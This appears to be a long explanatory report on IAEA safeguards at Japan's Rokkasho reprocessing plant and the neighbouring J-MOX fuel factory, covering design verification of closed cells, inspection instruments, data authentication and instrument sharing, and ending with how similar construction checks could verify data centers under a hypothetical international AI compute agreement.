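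The inspectors needed what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken grounds for believing that something once verified has not changed. In much of the agency's work, inspectors can recover from a lapse. For example, if someone breaks the seal on a plutonium store, inspectors can count and measure the canisters again. They can't re-inspect the pipes in a radioactive cell this way, so a lapse there may leave permanent doubt about whether the pipes have changed.

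The IAEA had already faced this problem at Tokai. According to Ehinger and Johnson, it learned there that for every initial design check, inspectors need a way either to maintain continuity of knowledge or to repeat the check throughout the plant's life. Inspectors had little chance of repeating checks in most of Rokkasho's cells, so they relied almost entirely on continuity of knowledge.

### The last check before closure

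Inspectors re-verified a random selection of the cell designs just before JNFL permanently closed the cells. Checking this late meant that they didn't need to know what had happened since the first verification. For example, if they first verified a cell in March and JNFL closed it in December, a second check in December would cover all nine months of work.

If inspectors re-verified one cell in four (the real share is unclear), an operator who had altered a single cell would have a 25% chance of having that cell checked again. This assumes that the operator didn't know the selection in advance, which was hard to arrange at Rokkasho because JNFL had to clear away a cell's scaffolding before inspectors could scan it. JNFL could solve this by clearing every cell before inspectors made their choice. Each scanned cell would also have to close immediately, since even a week's delay would give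 contractors another 21 shifts in which to alter it.

Inspectors kept the documents from their tracing of the critical pipe runs, and they had laser scans of many cells. They stored the drawings under joint seal, which protects the drawings but not the cells. A seal on a cell's hatch would show whether anyone had opened it, but seals can fail. LASCAR, the forum that advised on safeguards for large plants, recommended two independent containment or surveillance measures for material that is difficult to reach, so that inspectors need not measure it again if one fails.

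If a closed cell had a hatch seal and a corridor camera, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.04%. A metal seal and an electric camera are a good pair because a power cut would affect only the camera.

Ehinger and Johnson admit that inspectors made great efforts to maintain continuity of knowledge, "although not always successfully." They don't name the cells or pipe runs affected, so it is hard to tell how serious the lapses were. A gap in the record would matter much less for a cooling-water line than for a line leaving a plutonium tank. Still, the lapses weaken any claim that the inspectors' original findings describe the whole plant today.

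### What inspectors can still check in a radioactive plant

The radiation that keeps inspectors out of a cell also keeps out workers who could alter its pipes by hand. The risk of undeclared changes is therefore highest between the last inspection and the introduction of spent fuel, and later whenever the operator cleans a cell so that people can work in it.

This protection is weaker towards the end of the process, after the plant has removed the fission products. Plutonium mainly emits alpha particles, which cannot penetrate skin, but it is very dangerous if inhaled. A worker in a sealed suit with its own air supply could probably enter some of these rooms. The plutonium is also most concentrated here, so a diverter would need a smaller pipe than elsewhere in the process.

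Inspectors can still search the outside of a closed cell for the far end of a secret line. They can rescan the corridors and service areas, compare the scans with the reference models, and look for new penetrations in accessible wall faces. However, a line could run from one closed cell into another and come out in a waste building that inspectors visit less often, so they have to check every accessible place in the plant where a line could come out.

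Measurements from the tanks also help. At Tokai, the IAEA found that detailed analysis of the data could often show whether the dip tubes were intact and air was flowing through them properly. According to Ehinger and Johnson, inspectors could in theory go back to some of Rokkasho's critical pipe runs, but only "with great difficulty."

The IAEA faced a more extreme loss of access at Fukushima Daiichi. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) reports that by the end of 2014 the agency had re-verified all the nuclear material there except the material in reactors 1 to 3, where radiation from the damaged cores was too intense. The IAEA keeps those three units under surveillance and monitoring. This is a sensible fallback, but it works best when inspectors know every route by which material could leave the building.

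### Tools for looking inside

Ehinger and Johnson wanted future plants to have remote viewing into the most important cells and a laser scanner that inspectors could take into contaminated areas. Durst and colleagues discussed robots and gamma cameras, which make images of radiation sources, and estimated their cost. The table shows how developed each idea was in 2009.

| Tool | What it could show | Status in 2009 | Estimated price |
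|---|---|---|---|
| Camera built into the cell | Equipment in its field of view | In use at Rokkasho, but to follow fuel | Not given |
| Laser scanner adapted for contaminated areas | Changes since the reference model | Proposed | Not given |
| Robot with sensors | Layout and radiation levels | In use at other nuclear sites, but probably not by the IAEA for design checks | $300,000 |
| Gamma camera combined with laser scanner | Pipes and vessels that contain radioactive material | Demonstrated in a laboratory | $500,000 |

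A radiation-hardened camera inside the cell monitors the shearing machine on each of Rokkasho's shearing lines. Two of the operator's cameras on each line can read the fuel's identification numbers, but inspectors have no independent assurance that those images are unaltered. A radiation-hardened camera could also show that the equipment in front of it has not changed. It can't see behind a tank, though, so a crowded cell would need several cameras, and they would have to be replaceable when they failed.

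A thick leaded-glass window would have no electronics to fail, but its position is fixed when the wall is built. Either way, the designers have to plan for inspection early.

If inspectors took a laser scanner into a contaminated cell, they might have to leave it there or clean it thoroughly before using it elsewhere, and its electronics would need to survive the radiation. A robot could carry the scanner in, but Idaho National Laboratory's experience shows that this might not be easy.

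In 2001 the laboratory sent a remote-controlled robot to map radiation and contamination in an area that had been closed to people for many years. The robot saved money and reduced people's exposure, but communication failures, inaccurate positioning and awkward controls eventually forced staff to go in themselves.

Researchers later improved the controls, and Durst and colleagues report that the robots' maps were typically accurate to within 2 cm. That would be accurate enough to find a new vessel but too coarse for small pipes. Some plant operators also worried that a robot could catch on a cable, damage it, and might then be stuck in a closed cell that nobody could enter to remove it.

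A gamma camera could find something that a laser scanner misses, because gamma rays can pass through a thin cover or a nearby pipe. Researchers at two American laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, combined the two in one instrument. They hid a metre-long source of radioactive europium to imitate an undeclared pipe, and the instrument located it.

However, they did this in an open room with one strong source. In a reprocessing cell, hundreds of declared pipes and vessels would also emit gamma rays. Each measurement also took between 30 minutes and several hours. At three hours each, measurements from eight positions in one cell would take a full day. The camera was bulky, and its detectors worked only at very low temperatures.

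A gamma camera can't detect a clean pipe, so it would have been no use during construction. Once someone has used a secret pipe, the residue may make it visible to the camera, even when the pipe is empty. The camera would probably work better near the dissolver than in the plutonium section, where the solution no longer contains the fission products that emit most of the penetrating gamma rays.

### Thirteen years of safety work

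The plant's long delay has made continuity of knowledge harder to maintain. When JNFL finished its spent-fuel tests in 2008, inspectors had reason to expect the building to stay much as they had verified it, but the safety rules of December 2013 required JNFL to change it.

World Nuclear News reports that, besides the flood protection and stronger pipework, JNFL has been adding equipment to deal with radioactivity in a severe accident, building a new emergency control room, protecting a cooling tower from tornadoes, and improving defences against internal fires. JNFL was also studying whether leaks of hot, high-pressure steam could damage control equipment, which might lead to further work. The rules also require countermeasures against hydrogen explosions and liquid waste boiling away.

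A new control room matters little for safeguards. Inspectors can measure it and check that it has no undeclared basement or connection to the process buildings. Additional pipes for emergency water or air would deserve more attention, because they might pass through cell walls or connect to tanks.

Japan has to tell the IAEA about such changes, as it does about new plants. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, its safeguards office usually passes on JNFL's design information through the foreign ministry. The office's inspectors also take part in the on-site design checks, which are to continue throughout the plant's life.

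According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA re-verifies design information at least once a year, usually when inspectors check the plant's stock of nuclear material. If it has done so at Rokkasho, it has re-verified the plant's design about a dozen times since the new safety rules took effect. But its internal manual says that a periodic check "is not a complete verification", and inspectors select only some of the objectives each time. If they covered four of the 16 activity types a year, they would need four years to cover them all.

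A modification can also trigger a separate check if it changes the plant's nominal capacity. Most safety work, such as strengthening pipe supports, would leave the capacity at 800 tonnes a year. In those cases, an additional visit would depend on whether the plant had formally entered a new phase, such as maintenance or modification, or on what Japan and the IAEA had agreed in their subsidiary arrangements.

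It is unclear to outsiders how inspectors have re-verified these changes and how much of the original verification still holds. World Nuclear News doesn't identify the pipes that JNFL strengthened or say whether any were in closed cells. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's account of safeguards at Rokkasho describes the general procedure but doesn't give results for individual modifications. Given the frequent contact at the site, the inspectors probably knew about such extensive work.

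### How to verify a declared change

Legitimate work in the plant can make an illegitimate change hard to spot. Suppose JNFL fitted 500 new braces to pipes in rooms that inspectors can still enter. The laser scanner's software would mark every brace in red. At ten minutes each, comparing the braces with drawings would take an inspector about 83 hours, and an extra branch pipe would be one more red patch among hundreds. Bean and colleagues say that one of inspectors' greatest needs is a way to pick out the changes that matter for safeguards without spending time on the rest.

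With only a scan from 2005 and another from 2026, inspectors would see two decades of changes at once. If they also scanned the room just before the contractors arrived, they could first confirm that nothing had changed since 2005. Comparing that scan with one taken after the work should then show only the declared changes, and inspectors could use the later scan as the new reference model, much as they update their model at Onkalo.

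If JNFL has to let workers into a closed cell to strengthen a pipe, inspectors could use the rare opportunity to re-scan the cell and retrace its critical lines before it is closed again. They would need to know about the work early enough to get to the site with a scanner, and the cell would have to be clean enough for both them and the scanner.

Inspectors could also compare JNFL's declaration to the IAEA with the design and construction plan it has to submit for the safety review. Both should describe the same pipes and walls, but for different purposes, so a discrepancy could reveal an omission. JNFL was still amending that plan in 2026, so inspectors may have to update their records again before the plant opens.

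### Remembering what inspectors saw

By the time JNFL resumes reprocessing, few of the inspectors who walked through the empty cells will probably still work for the IAEA. The agency's Rokkasho project had five heads between 1991 and 2006. Ehinger and Johnson expect the loss of experienced people to remain a problem for the IAEA.

By 2009, about six years after the IAEA began using the laser scanner, a quarter of the inspectors trained on it had left. At that rate, only about 13 of the original 40 would remain in 2027. Inspectors who join after a cell is closed can be trained on the scanner, but they have no first-hand knowledge of what the cell looked like.

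Virtual models might help inspectors. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed software that combines drawings and photographs into a virtual model. Inspectors can move through the model and attach notes from earlier visits to the relevant equipment. At the 2009 workshop in Idaho, participants toured a virtual model of a nuclear facility and then visited the real building the next day. Bean and colleagues report that the participants recognized features they had seen in the model.

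Durst and colleagues estimated that a model of a small or medium-sized facility would cost $50,000, plus $200,000 for the computer and software. A model of Rokkasho would probably cost much more. Such a model is also based on the operator's declaration, so new inspectors could learn a layout that never quite matched the plant. They would need to see which parts earlier inspectors had checked against the actual cell and which came only from the drawings.

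Idaho National Laboratory wrote software that compares a scan of an old photographic print with a new digital picture. In a demonstration with a photograph of a uranium enrichment plant, it found alterations that were almost invisible to the naked eye. But the second picture was a digitally edited version of the first, so the test did not include the differences in camera position and lighting that inspectors would face after 20 years. Inspectors cannot take a new picture inside a closed cell, so a fading Polaroid may be the best record left.

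Disks fail and new software may be unable to open old files, so someone has to copy Rokkasho's scans to new equipment every few years and sometimes convert them to another format. Because the files have to stay at the plant under joint control, both the inspectors and the Japanese authorities need to watch this work. Otherwise, if a pipe were missing from the converted model, they couldn't tell whether it was a software error or a deliberate deletion.

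Japan may have a better institutional memory than the IAEA. Its Nuclear Material Control Center, which receives most of its budget from the government, dates from 1972. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the center keeps the design questionnaires and the results of state inspections in a database. This archive could help the IAEA fill gaps in its records, but inspectors would then rely on the state they are supposed to check.

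Inspectors could reduce this dependence by computing a cryptographic hash of each scan, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the design, so they could take it to Vienna even though the scan has to stay in Rokkasho. Years later, a new inspector could recompute the hash and compare it with the one in Vienna to check whether the file had changed. After each format conversion, the inspectors would need to check the new file against the old one and record a new hash.

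## Building inspection instruments into the plant

The IAEA reviewed safeguards at Tokai in 1987, when the plant had been running for nine years. Inspectors had already tried to add instruments that the plant's designers had not planned for, but Ehinger and Johnson describe the early additions as "either unusable or inadequate". The review listed 28 improvements, which the IAEA worked on for about ten years.

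The plant's original measuring equipment could not send readings to a computer, so the operator had to fit new systems as the technology became available. Getting the readings to the inspectors was harder. Ehinger and Johnson call it "nearly impossible" to install data lines in a finished plant. Workers would have to drill through each shielding wall on the route without letting contamination out, and then seal the hole.

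The IAEA also wanted equipment that could take samples with no inspector present, but concluded that installing it at Tokai would be too intrusive and expensive. The plant still needed an inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever it ran, and more for the monthly stocktaking. For 200 days of operation, this required at least 600 inspector shifts.

The alternative is safeguards by design, which means planning for inspection from the first design stage rather than adding it later. The idea predates Rokkasho, where JNFL broke ground in 1993. In *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) studied a large American plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. They wanted designers to provide for surveillance devices, protect them from tampering, and pay attention to the number of penetrations. Designers have to compromise on that number,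 because many instruments need their own penetration.

### What an instrument needs from the building

A radiation detector outside a cell needs a hole in the wall. The main gamma rays from old spent fuel, which come from caesium-137, lose half their strength in about 5 cm of concrete. After a metre, or 20 halvings, about a millionth is left, so a detector behind a solid wall would barely register a fuel assembly. The hole has to point at the place where the fuel passes, and whatever fills it must shield people in the corridor as effectively as the concrete would. This is easier to design in from the start than to add to a finished wall, where a contractor would probably have to cut through steel reinforcement and the operator might then have to show that the wall could still withstand an earthquake.

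The signal also needs a protected route to the inspectors' office. Johnson and Ehinger mention safeguards conduit, a closed pipe around the cable that makes it hard to reach the cable without leaving a trace. If the cable is an optical fibre, inspectors can check it with a reflectometer, which sends in a pulse of light and times the reflections:

distance to reflection = speed of light in the fibre × delay / 2

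Light travels through the fibre at about 204,000 km a second, so a reflection that returns after 1 microsecond comes from a point about 102 metres away. If that point reflected no light when the inspectors installed the fibre, someone may have since cut and rejoined the fibre there.

An unattended instrument has to keep working when the plant's power fails, since a diverter could otherwise cut the power and remove plutonium during the outage. Equipment that draws 100 watts needs a 7.2 kWh battery to run for three days. The designer has to leave room for the battery and the equipment cabinet, with enough space in front of the cabinet for an inspector to open it and change parts. The cabinet should be a tamper-indicating enclosure, which nobody can open without leaving visible evidence.

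Repairs are a particular problem at Rokkasho because it is so far from Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson recommend instruments made of exchangeable modules, with spares on site. Technicians at headquarters could then use the instrument's diagnostic data to tell an inspector which module to replace.

### What is installed at Rokkasho

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems for safeguards and about 70 surveillance cameras, which together produce hundreds of signals. Ehinger and Johnson think a plant closer to Vienna could have relied more on inspectors and less on expensive unattended equipment. The table covers the main systems they describe along the plutonium's route.

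| Part of the plant | Instruments | What inspectors can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel pond | 12 cameras above the ponds and 6 under water; 8 neutron and 8 gamma detectors | Fuel arriving, and transport casks leaving empty |
| Fuel-shearing cells | 4 units that combine a camera with radiation detectors; 1 radiation-hardened camera on each line | Fuel moving to the shearing machine |
| Main process | High-accuracy pressure gauges on 12 tanks; signals from the operator's instruments on 80 other vessels | Solution moving from tank to tank |
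| MOX powder production | 142 neutron detectors on glove boxes | Plutonium in each box |
| Route to the powder store | Neutron counters and 8 cameras | Filled canisters on their way to storage |

(A glove box is a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves.)

The inspectors took part in calibrating slightly fewer than 100 vessels, close to the combined total of 92 for the 12 most important tanks and 80 other vessels. On the 12 tanks, the inspectors' gauges connect directly to the dip tubes. During commissioning, these gauges measured volume to within 0.05%.

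Early planning simplified the wiring for the 142 glove-box detectors. Groups of up to eight detectors share a hub, and a single fibre-optic loop links all 30 hubs to the computer that collects the data. Running a separate cable from each detector to the computer would have taken far more space in the walls and ducts.

Rokkasho also has the unattended sampling that the IAEA could not add at Tokai. The plant has 23 sampling benches in six buildings, and each can draw from up to 24 vessels. A needle fills a small evacuated vial, and a pneumatic tube carries the vial at 20 metres a second to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese inspectors. The operator owns the sampling equipment, so the inspectors installed their own light-beam sensors to track the vials and record their travel times. A vial should cover 400 metres in 20 seconds, and the inspectors would look into the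 delay if it took 50.

Ehinger and Johnson think Rokkasho has too many cameras, and that the designers could have found a more automated solution in many difficult places. The pictures take a long time to review. If each of 70 cameras took one picture a minute, they would produce 100,800 a day, and an inspector who spent a second on each would need 28 hours. Review software helps, but Ehinger and Johnson still call the work extensive.

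A camera that records only when something moves would reduce the number of pictures inspectors have to review. In the powder store, for example, a switch on the rail or hatch triggers the camera at the unloading position. If 70 cameras each recorded 20 movements a day, with five pictures per movement, an inspector could look at all 7,000 pictures in about two hours. The inspector would then depend on the switch as well as the camera, so the switch would need protection too.

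### Following fuel to the shearing machine

The four units in the shearing section sit in openings through the walls of the mechanical cells. Each contains a digital camera, a neutron detector and an ionization chamber (a gas-filled vessel in which gamma rays produce a small electric current). Together they track the fuel as it arrives in the feeding cell, moves by tilting crane to the shearing cell, and is sheared.

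Neutron and gamma detectors together help inspectors tell spent fuel from other objects. Spent fuel emits both neutrons and gamma rays, while metal parts that became radioactive in a reactor emit gamma rays but essentially no neutrons. An unirradiated steel dummy would emit neither, even if it looked like fuel on camera. Inspectors use the same differences at the pond, where used control components also pass the detectors.

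The order of the signals shows which way the fuel moved. If the detectors register an assembly in the feeding cell at 10:00 and in the shearing cell at 10:40, that fits a normal transfer. If the feeding cell's detectors register the assembly again at 10:20 and nothing reaches the shearing cell, it may have gone back the way it came. The cause may only be a crane breakdown, which inspectors can check by looking at the pictures from 10:20 and asking the operator for its records.

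The units can't establish how much plutonium an assembly contains. Assemblies emit different amounts of radiation depending on how long they were in the reactor and how long ago they were removed, so a few missing fuel rods might go unnoticed. If someone swapped two assemblies and altered the operator's pictures of their identification numbers, the radiation signals might look normal.

Three units of the same type monitor the drums of hulls, the pieces of metal tubing left after the acid has dissolved the fuel. They record each drum's number and track it from the filling station to a measuring station and then to waste storage. Without them, someone could fill a drum with undissolved fuel and bypass the measuring station.

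Mounting the equipment in the wall rather than inside the cell shields part of it and, if the designers allowed for it, probably lets workers pull the unit out from the corridor side for repair. But the camera's view is fixed. If the operator later moved the crane's route by two metres, the camera might capture only the edge of the fuel, and making a new opening would mean cutting a wall that had faced spent fuel.

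### Requirements that came too late

JNFL's rigid contracts and the IAEA's unsettled approach limited the value of seeing the drawings early. They also made it hard to plan for instruments, because a contractor can't leave space for an instrument without a description of it.

JNFL can preprogram its sampling system to draw samples automatically, but the system can sample only a limited number of vessels at once. At the monthly stocktaking, inspectors wanted random samples from many vessels at the same moment, while the solution was still moving through the plant. They couldn't get enough samples to be statistically adequate, so the IAEA had to introduce checks about every ten days that needed fewer samples each time. A system designed for the inspectors' purposes might have avoided this, though fast sampling of dozens of radioactive tanks would have been expensive in any case.

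The inspectors' data system also came late. Its software collects readings from around the plant, compares them with the operator's declarations and flags discrepancies. It can do this automatically only if the readings and declarations arrive in compatible formats. For example, if the operator declares one figure for a whole batch but the instruments record each tank separately, the software cannot match them without further information.

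Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA started this system "much too late", which led to costly changes in the format of JNFL's declarations and in how the parties transmitted data. In their view, the operator, the state and the IAEA should specify their data systems during the original design. The three systems need to exchange information but must remain independent, and the inspectors' system should have no physical connection to the plant's controls, so that it can't interfere with them.

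Ehinger and Johnson give no total for the cost of these late changes, so it is hard to say how much earlier planning would have saved. In contrast to their list of failures, Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL*, present Rokkasho as a successful example of cooperation and say the parties could not have reached an agreed result without it. The team came from the IAEA, JNFL and Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, and its first author, Shirley Johnson, also helped write the critical accounts. Both descriptions are probably right, since the parties cooperated well enough to add what was missing but would have had less to add if they had planned earlier.

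In 2019 the IAEA published guidance for designers of reprocessing plants that encourages all parties to discuss safeguards from the earliest design stage. Safeguards by design remains voluntary and adds nothing to a state's legal duties, so a company can still sign construction contracts before the inspectors have decided what they need. Early consultation helps only if the IAEA has staff ready to specify dimensions, cable routes and data formats.

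### Making sure the data are genuine

Most of the shared instruments at Rokkasho originally had little or no authentication, meaning measures to show that data came from the stated instrument and were not altered. Adding these measures later greatly increased the cost.

Hakkila and colleagues had put the importance of trustworthy data into a formula in 1981. In simplified notation, it is

assurance = 1 − (1 − accounting × integrity of its data) × (1 − monitoring × integrity of its data) × (1 − other checks)

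Each term runs from 0 to 1. Suppose accounting has a 6% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, as in the earlier calculation for a full year at Rokkasho, and sensors at the plant's openings have a 95% chance. If all the data are trustworthy and there are no other checks, the overall assurance is 1 − 0.94 × 0.05, or about 95%. If inspectors put the integrity of the sensor data at 50%, the assurance falls to 1 − 0.94 × 0.525, or about 51%. Even perfect sensors would raise it only to 53% if data integrity stayed at 50%.

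Calculations for Barnwell by Hakkila and colleagues support the figure of 95%. In the fuel storage and shearing areas, they calculated a chance of more than 95% that sensors would raise at least one alarm if someone removed 8 kg of plutonium, even gradually over a year, with 0.019 false alarms a day, or about seven a year. In the plutonium storage area, the chance was as high for a quick theft but fell to 19% if the diverter spread the removal over 360 days. These results assume that real sensors would perform like the models, and Hakkila and colleagues cautioned that nobody could yet properly quantify the integrity of the data. The formula also treats the different measures as independent, although one corrupt insider might defeat several.

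Encryption can protect data on the way to the inspectors. An instrument can also use a secret key to add a digital signature to each reading. If someone changes the reading from 300 litres to 290, the signature no longer matches. But a valid signature shows only that the reading has not changed since the instrument signed it. Someone could still put a lead plate in front of a gamma detector, which would then sign a reading that was too low. The underwater cameras at Rokkasho's pond are used to detect this kind of shielding and to check that the casks are empty.

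Inspectors can compare gauge readings from neighbouring tanks. If one tank loses 500 litres and the next gains only 480, their software raises an alarm. Someone diverting the other 20 litres would have to falsify at least one reading to hide it. The software can also compare how a tank fills and empties with its normal pattern.

This check was already useful at Karlsruhe, where inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts had no authentication, but the operator would have found it very hard to falsify the traces of many moving pens consistently. On a digital system, one program could alter every reading at once. Inspectors therefore also need checks outside the data system, such as attaching their own portable pressure gauge during a surprise visit.

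Ehinger and Johnson want an independent party to test every system for vulnerabilities, including those that belong to the IAEA alone. That seems right, since the people who design a protective measure are seldom the best at finding its weaknesses.

### Sharing instruments or owning them

Ehinger and Johnson group the measuring, surveillance and sampling equipment at Rokkasho into 18 kinds of system. The IAEA shares 12 with Japan's state inspectors and five with both the state inspectors and JNFL. Only one, a scale and gamma detector for checking uranium product, belongs to the IAEA alone.

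LASCAR, the advisory forum, preferred separate instruments in principle but recognized that the IAEA might have to share instruments for lack of money and space. Johnson and Ehinger agree that the cost at such a large plant is beyond the IAEA's means. Space can be an even stronger reason to share, because a tank has a limited number of dip tubes and two sets of detectors around one glove box could get in the workers' way. Sharing also means fewer holes in the walls and less equipment to repair.

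The argument for separate instruments is that the operator may want to hide a loss, and the IAEA has to consider that the state may be helping. Sharing instruments could show them what to declare. If JNFL measures 300 litres in a tank but sees the IAEA's figure of 298 before making its declaration, it can declare 298 and hide the discrepancy. IAEA policy is therefore that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive its verification data until the operator has submitted its declaration. Shared systems may need software to withhold the data until then.

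Sharing an instrument doesn't always save money. In a hypothetical example, two separate instruments at $100,000 each cost $200,000, while one shared instrument with $20,000 of built-in authentication costs $120,000. But if the parties have to add authentication later for $120,000, the shared instrument costs $220,000, more than two separate ones.

Similarly, the inspectors had planned to share Rokkasho's system for measuring drums of waste from MOX production with JNFL, but the IAEA decided that the cost of authentication was not justified. Instead, inspectors select drums at random and measure them with a gamma detector on a trolley. This takes about 15 minutes a drum and should detect less than 1 gram of plutonium. It works well for drums because inspectors can bring the detector to them, which they can't do with a tank in a closed cell.

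After their experience at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson recommended in 2009 that each party have its own instruments wherever possible. They thought IAEA ownership might have been cheaper in the end, but accepted that the parties would always have to share in some places. A year later they wrote more mildly that separate ownership "may be a better choice when possible." The evidence supports separate instruments for the few measurements on which everything else depends, such as the volumes in the accountancy vessels. For a less important tank, a shared gauge with authentication planned from the start seems good enough.

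### The fuel factory next door

At J-MOX, the neighbouring MOX fuel factory, the parties started earlier relative to construction. The IAEA set up its project in 2005 and drafted a safeguards approach in 2006, four years before construction began. At the reprocessing plant, it had opened its project office only two years before construction.

Chew and colleagues describe a joint technical committee of the IAEA, JNFL, Japan's safeguards office and the Nuclear Material Control Center that has met since early 2006. It meets twice a year, mostly at Rokkasho, and uses what its members learned from the reprocessing plant. The committee must approve a shared instrument's requirements and conceptual design before work moves to the next stage, and must later approve its test results and maintenance plan. It should therefore notice missing authentication while the design is still on paper.

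The IAEA plans more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras for J-MOX. Most of this equipment will again be for joint use, despite the criticism of shared equipment at Rokkasho. The parties are trying to make sharing cheaper by standardizing components and data-collection software. They also test some instruments before installing them. A detector for complete fuel assemblies is being tested at an older Japanese MOX plant, and Los Alamos is testing one for plutonium canisters.

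During JNFL's virtual tours, the parties agree on where to place these instruments. If a detector would block a worker's access to a glove box, they can move the detector in the model and change the wall opening on the drawing. At Tokai, such a problem would have been found only after construction was finished.

Early planning has not solved every difficult technical problem. JNFL will own the system that measures plutonium left in J-MOX's glove boxes, and in about 2024, some 18 years after the committee first met, the IAEA was still working out how to split off its own copy of the signals securely. It had asked for American help because Los Alamos was already developing the system for JNFL. The problem was at least found before installation, when it is much better to deal with it.

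Delays at J-MOX have also created problems that the reprocessing plant's planners had less reason to expect. JNFL meant to finish J-MOX in 2012, but construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and until 2022 the main process building got little further than its foundations. Meanwhile prices rose, and the IAEA had to revise its 2006 approach to match its newer objectives for Japan. Chew and colleagues also warn that stored equipment may deteriorate and its software may be out of date before the plant opens. Cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them elsewhere.

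Wall openings and cable ducts last as long as the building, so designers should settle their positions and leave some spare room before the concrete is poured. The parties can choose the cameras and computers years later, provided they have already agreed on the equipment's size, power supply and connections.

J-MOX is still unfinished in 2026. *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (World Nuclear News, 2024) reports that when JNFL announced the current target of fiscal 2027, it blamed the time the regulator's review was taking. JNFL obtained its third design and construction approval for J-MOX in May 2026, according to an energy-policy document on Yonago City's website. The application covered about 500 pieces of equipment, according to JAIF, including machines for mixing and pressing powder, radiation monitors and emergency power supplies. JNFL cannot install equipment,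 including the IAEA's, until the regulator has completed the relevant reviews. It is unclear whether the May approval covers any of the IAEA's instruments.

The March 2028 completion target looks ambitious. Aomori Prefecture put construction at about 17% complete at the end of July 2024, 22 months after work resumed. Even if JNFL did all of that work in those 22 months, it averaged less than 0.8% a month, and it would have needed to average about 1.9% a month from then on to meet the target. But construction doesn't progress evenly, and the work may speed up now that JNFL has the third approval.

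Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (2026) plans to start making fuel only in fiscal 2030, after testing product quality. That year it expects to process 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 250 significant quantities. If completion is delayed again, the IAEA will have to pay its project staff for longer and may have to replace instruments before they have measured plutonium.

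## Data centers: checking floor plans and power feeds during construction

If several governments agreed to limit the computing power used for AI, inspectors would have to confirm that a new data center contained only the declared computing halls and could power only the declared number of accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. No such agreement exists in 2026, but the task would resemble the one at Rokkasho because hidden halls and power cables, like hidden pipes, are easiest to find during construction.

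A data center has fewer kinds of equipment than a reprocessing plant. Electricity arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables carry it to halls filled with rows of server racks. Some sites also burn gas to generate their own power, and most have backup diesel generators. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which pumps and fans must remove from the building.

### Where construction fits in the existing proposals

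In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that inspectors would have to detect the construction of unauthorized data centers as well as unauthorized training of AI models. They describe ten methods, including satellite images, customs records, energy monitoring and visits to assess a data center's size.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how chips are used. Its goals are to verify that a state's AI models were produced as declared and have the required properties, that all computing in known data centers is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. It proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.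 Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, although the technical ones still need substantial research. Construction checks would support the goals concerning known and hidden data centers, since inspectors can't account for the computing in a hall they don't know about.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting existing data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor buildings, but they expect tracking the chips to be more reliable because the chip supply chain is narrow, a secret data center may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

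This is a good argument against relying on floor plans alone. But a chip count will be wrong if its starting figure is wrong, and a country with its own chip factories could leave some of their output unrecorded. If inspectors know how much power a declared building can draw, they can at least put an upper limit on how many unrecorded chips could run there.

The inspection steps below are inferred from the Rokkasho case, and the data center in them is invented.

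### The declaration

The state would declare the floor plan of every level, with each rack position marked. It would also supply a single-line diagram, which shows the electrical system from the grid to the racks, with the rating of every transformer, switchboard and generator. A similar drawing would cover the cooling. The declaration should also give the type and number of accelerators and any plans to expand.

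Inspectors can check these documents against one another before they visit. Suppose the state declares 23,040 Rubin accelerators, NVIDIA's 2026 model. They come in racks of 72, so the site needs 320 racks. If the floor plan shows 448 rack positions, the other 128 could hold another 9,216 accelerators.

A data center may have a legitimate reason to have more space and power than its first accelerators need. NVIDIA advises customers to build the space, power, cooling and network for the largest number of accelerators they might ever install, and to install only what they need at first. Inspectors would treat the empty positions like the spare sleeves in Rokkasho's walls, listing them and rechecking them on every visit.

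### From the excavation to the finished shell

Most data centers stand on a shallow slab, so inspectors would need an explanation for a deep excavation. Trenches are more important to check, because they hold the buried ducts that carry power cables from the substation to the data halls.

An undeclared cable could be quite thin. For an ordinary three-phase supply, and ignoring small corrections, the current is

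current = power / (√3 × voltage)

A 5 MW feed at 20,000 volts carries about 144 amperes, which a bundle of cables less than 10 cm across can handle. Inspectors would therefore have to walk each trench before the contractor fills it in, count the ducts, and find both ends of each one. If the trench has already been filled, ground-penetrating radar might still find the cable, at least in dry soil.

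Once the shell is up, inspectors can check for hidden rooms by comparing the outside dimensions with the sum of the rooms and walls, as they did at Rokkasho. A hidden room could be small. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's standard layout, fits 1,152 accelerators into each 5 MW unit, which is only 16 racks. At 3 square metres per rack, including the aisles, they would take up about 50 square metres, the size of a classroom. The unexplained 3.3 metres in the earlier example would be enough if the building were 20 metres wide.

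A state could also put the racks in a room it had declared as a storeroom or workshop. Inspectors would have to check whether each room's connections fit its declared use, since a storeroom doesn't need a heavy power cable or a coolant pipe.

### Tracing each power feed

Inspectors would start at every possible source of electricity: the grid lines, on-site turbines and generators, and any cable from a neighbouring property. They would follow each feed through the transformers and switchboards to the racks, checking it against the single-line diagram. As with pipes, every branch must end at a point shown on the diagram.

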